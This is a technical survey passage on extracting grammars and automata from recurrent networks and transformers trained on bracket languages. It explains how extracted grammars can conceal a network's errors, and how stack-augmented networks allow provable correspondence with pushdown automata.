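In this experiment, a grammar is "correct" if it matches the language the network was supposed to learn. Yellin and Weiss intended this, as they wanted a grammar that explains what the network has learnt and also extends it to unbounded depth. They report that they can recover the right grammar even when the network generalises badly. This is useful to someone who wants to know the rule behind the training data, but the method can remove the errors that someone verifying the network is looking for.

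The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on $a^n b^n$ in 2018 accepts $a^{39}b^{40}$. Suppose that an extraction from this GRU stopped at $n = 20$, and that the automata up to that point followed a consistent pattern. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm would return the grammar of $a^n b^n$. We could then correctly prove that no word the grammar generates, at any depth, has more $b$'s than $a$'s, but the GRU would still violate this property at depth 39.

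A truncated DFA is less misleading than the grammar in this respect. If the DFA stops at depth 20, anyone who inspects it can see that it has no states for deeper words. The grammar is based on the same evidence, but it also specifies which words of depth 1,000 are accepted.

Filtering out rare patterns adds to the problem. Some of these patterns are artefacts of L*, but others come from the network's mistakes. The network has classified every counterexample that Weiss and colleagues' teacher returns, so a pattern that appears only once may still reflect something the network does. Yellin and Weiss found that their grammars became much worse without the filter, but they judged the grammars against the intended language.

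The grammar can still help find violations. It describes which words the network should accept at any depth, so a tester can generate deep words from it, change a bracket or two, and run the network on the changed words. Testing $a^n b^{n+1}$ for $n$ up to 100 takes 100 runs and would find a violation in the GRU.

### Learning from trees

In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) learn the nesting directly instead of guessing from a sequence. The user specifies which letters open and which close. Each well-matched word then becomes a tree in which an opening bracket has a left branch for what it encloses and a right branch for its closing bracket and everything after that. In the tree for "(())", the inner pair is on the left branch of the outer opening bracket, and the last ")" is on the right.

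A tree automaton assigns one of finitely many states to each node of a tree, working up from the leaves. Because the tree already shows which brackets belong together, a few states can handle brackets nested to any depth. A version of L* for trees can therefore finish on balanced brackets, unlike L* for words. Barbot and colleagues test a proposed grammar against the network by combining random sampling with a guided search through the network's states.

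Some trees don't correspond to a well-matched word in this way, for example because an opening bracket lacks its closing bracket. When the learner queries such a tree, the method answers "no" without running the network. The extracted grammar therefore contains only well-matched words, whatever the network does, so checking that it accepts only balanced brackets would be pointless.

da Silva and Yovine measured how much this hides. They took a transformer trained on one type of bracket and ran the learner with sampled trees instead of the search through internal states. After 136 queries it returned a perfect two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. During the same run, they also gave the transformer the badly matched words that the method would normally have skipped. It accepted 33 of 78.

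They then changed the learner so that it used the transformer's answers on these words. The learner explored much further and queried the transformer on 12,001 badly matched words, of which the transformer accepted 9,535. Of these, 4,464 had a closing bracket too many and 5,071 had an opening bracket too many. The tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53, but the grammar built from it still covered only well-matched words and agreed with the original grammar on the words tested. A verifier who received only the grammar would again conclude that the transformer rejects unbalanced input.

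This error comes from assuming that the network belongs to the class of machines the learner can represent. Great depth did not cause it, since the sampled trees were at most five levels deep. The larger tree automaton does include badly matched words, but its agreement with the transformer was checked on random samples, so it gives only a statistical guarantee.

Other learners depend less on the user or on queries. Jia and Tan's *V-Star* (2024) learns visibly pushdown grammars from program inputs such as JSON and XML, and also infers which parts of the input open and close a level of nesting. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025), in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, learn from a fixed set of labelled words without queries. Their running example uses 11 words, none with more than two levels of nesting, so anything the grammar implies about a third level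 is an extrapolation.

### Learning counter automata

Most algorithms for learning one-counter automata also build DFAs that are correct up to larger and larger bounds, then look for a part that repeats. These algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, because a small machine may repeat itself only after a very long stretch.

*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* gives an example in which the input begins with $n$ $a$'s, followed by a letter that stands for a prime, and the machine must check whether that prime divides $n$. Its behaviour repeats every 6 counts if the primes are 2 and 3. With the six primes up to 13, it repeats only every 30,030 counts, although a one-counter automaton needs just a few dozen states. A learner that assumed a shorter period would misclassify some words that reach higher counts.

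Many of these algorithms also require queries that return the counter's value after a given word, including those in *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (2021) and *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025). A trained network has no labelled counter to read this value from. For brackets, the tester could use the true depth, but the network's own count may differ from it, and a safety check has to find any such difference.

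OL*, the algorithm in *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time*, removes both obstacles because it runs in polynomial time without querying counter values. It first learns a DFA that is correct on words up to a certain length, then searches that DFA for series of states that correspond to the same control state at evenly spaced counts, such as 5, 8 and 11. Each series shows how a control state behaves as the count rises.

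OL* requires a teacher that either confirms the proposed machine or returns the shortest word on which it is wrong. Such a teacher can exist if the target is a known one-counter automaton. For a trained network, nobody can provide the confirmation without a proof that the network behaves like a one-counter automaton of limited size. An imperfect teacher may confirm a machine that is wrong. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024) report in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries* that an earlier method compared machines only up to a limited count, so it could declare two different machines equivalent. They tested their own method on randomly generated automata with 2 to 15 states, which have an exact answer to compare with.

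### Networks with a built-in stack

Another option is to give the network a separate stack, so that one doesn't have to be found in its state vector. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, connected a recurrent network to a continuous stack. Each symbol on this stack has a length of at most 1, and the network can add or remove a fraction of a symbol. Small changes to the weights therefore cause small changes to the stack, so the network can be trained by gradient descent. After training, they rounded the network and its stack to a discrete pushdown automaton. For balanced brackets, $1^n0^n$ and a palindrome language, the extracted automata were correct on words of any length.

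That result is about the rounded machine. Before rounding, the network still uses a continuous stack, and its errors may build up. The same is true of more recent designs. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes stacks whose reading blends the possible top elements according to the weight the network gives each action. If the network gives 95% of the weight to removing a symbol, the reading still contains some of the old top element.

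A network with a stack also may not learn to use it correctly. *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory* (2024) tested a recurrent network with a stack on brackets of several types. The network's accuracy fell quickly as the test words became longer, especially with three types.

### Proving that the network follows the machine

A proof about a pushdown automaton carries over to a network if a simulation pairs the network's states with the automaton's configurations. There are infinitely many pairs, so proving that the simulation holds requires a general argument instead of a list.

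The argument is short for the hand-written ReLU counter in the running example. In exact arithmetic, the network's value equals the count at the start, and each letter changes both by the same amount, so they stay equal. For a trained LSTM, one might try to show that the value always stays within 0.5 of the count. This fails if the steps up and down differ in size, because nothing in the update reduces the accumulated error.

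Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, designed a differentiable stack that corrects its own errors. At each step, it blends the results of adding a symbol, removing one and doing nothing. It then passes every entry through a steep sigmoid,

$$h_H(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Hx}}, \qquad x = \text{blended value} - \tfrac12,$$

which pushes values above one half towards 1 and values below it towards 0. With $H = 20$, an entry that should be 1 but has slipped to 0.8 returns to 0.9975.

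They prove that if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and $H$ is large enough, a network whose state and stack are within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal pushdown automaton before a step is still within $\varepsilon$ after it. Since the two agree at the start, they stay within $\varepsilon$ at every step. The set of network states within $\varepsilon$ of the matching ideal configuration is therefore an inductive invariant. If the network's yes-or-no answer tolerates errors of size $\varepsilon$, it accepts the same words as the automaton, and any safety proof about the automaton also holds for the network.

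The theorem applies only to weights that encode a known automaton, or to weights close enough to those. For a trained network, somebody must first identify the automaton from the weights and check how close the weights are to ones that encode it. A physical stack also has a maximum capacity, so the guarantee doesn't cover words that need more, unless the system rejects them.

*The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (Mali, Ororbia and Giles, 2019) describes a network with an exact stack. The network rounds each stack action to add, remove or do nothing, and each state neuron to 0 or 1. A controller with ten state neurons therefore has at most 1,024 states. With two types of bracket, there are four input letters and three possible tops of the stack (either opening bracket or the bottom), which gives at most 12,288 combinations. One could run the controller on all of them and record its pushdown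 automaton as a table, without sampling words or guessing how it handles more deeply nested ones. The paper's design complicates this because the neurons that encode the top of the stack take random values within small intervals. Each table entry would have to hold for every value in its interval, which interval arithmetic can check.

An exact stack makes the extracted machine faithful to the network, but the network may still have learnt a bad rule. Mali and colleagues found that, for two types of bracket, networks generalised to longer words only if some of the grammar's rules were built in before training. If the network has learnt a bad rule, saturation will find the resulting violation at whatever depth it occurs, and the same violation will occur in the network.

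A grammar extracted from an ordinary network can also become part of the system. If "accept" means "allow", the system can be built to allow an input only when both the network and the grammar accept it. Every allowed input then belongs to the grammar's language, so a safety proof about the grammar covers the combined system even where the network miscounts. For the GRU trained on $a^n b^n$, this would block $a^{39}b^{40}$, which the GRU wrongly accepts. The system would still wrongly reject $a^n b^n$ from $n = 199$ onwards, because the GRU does.
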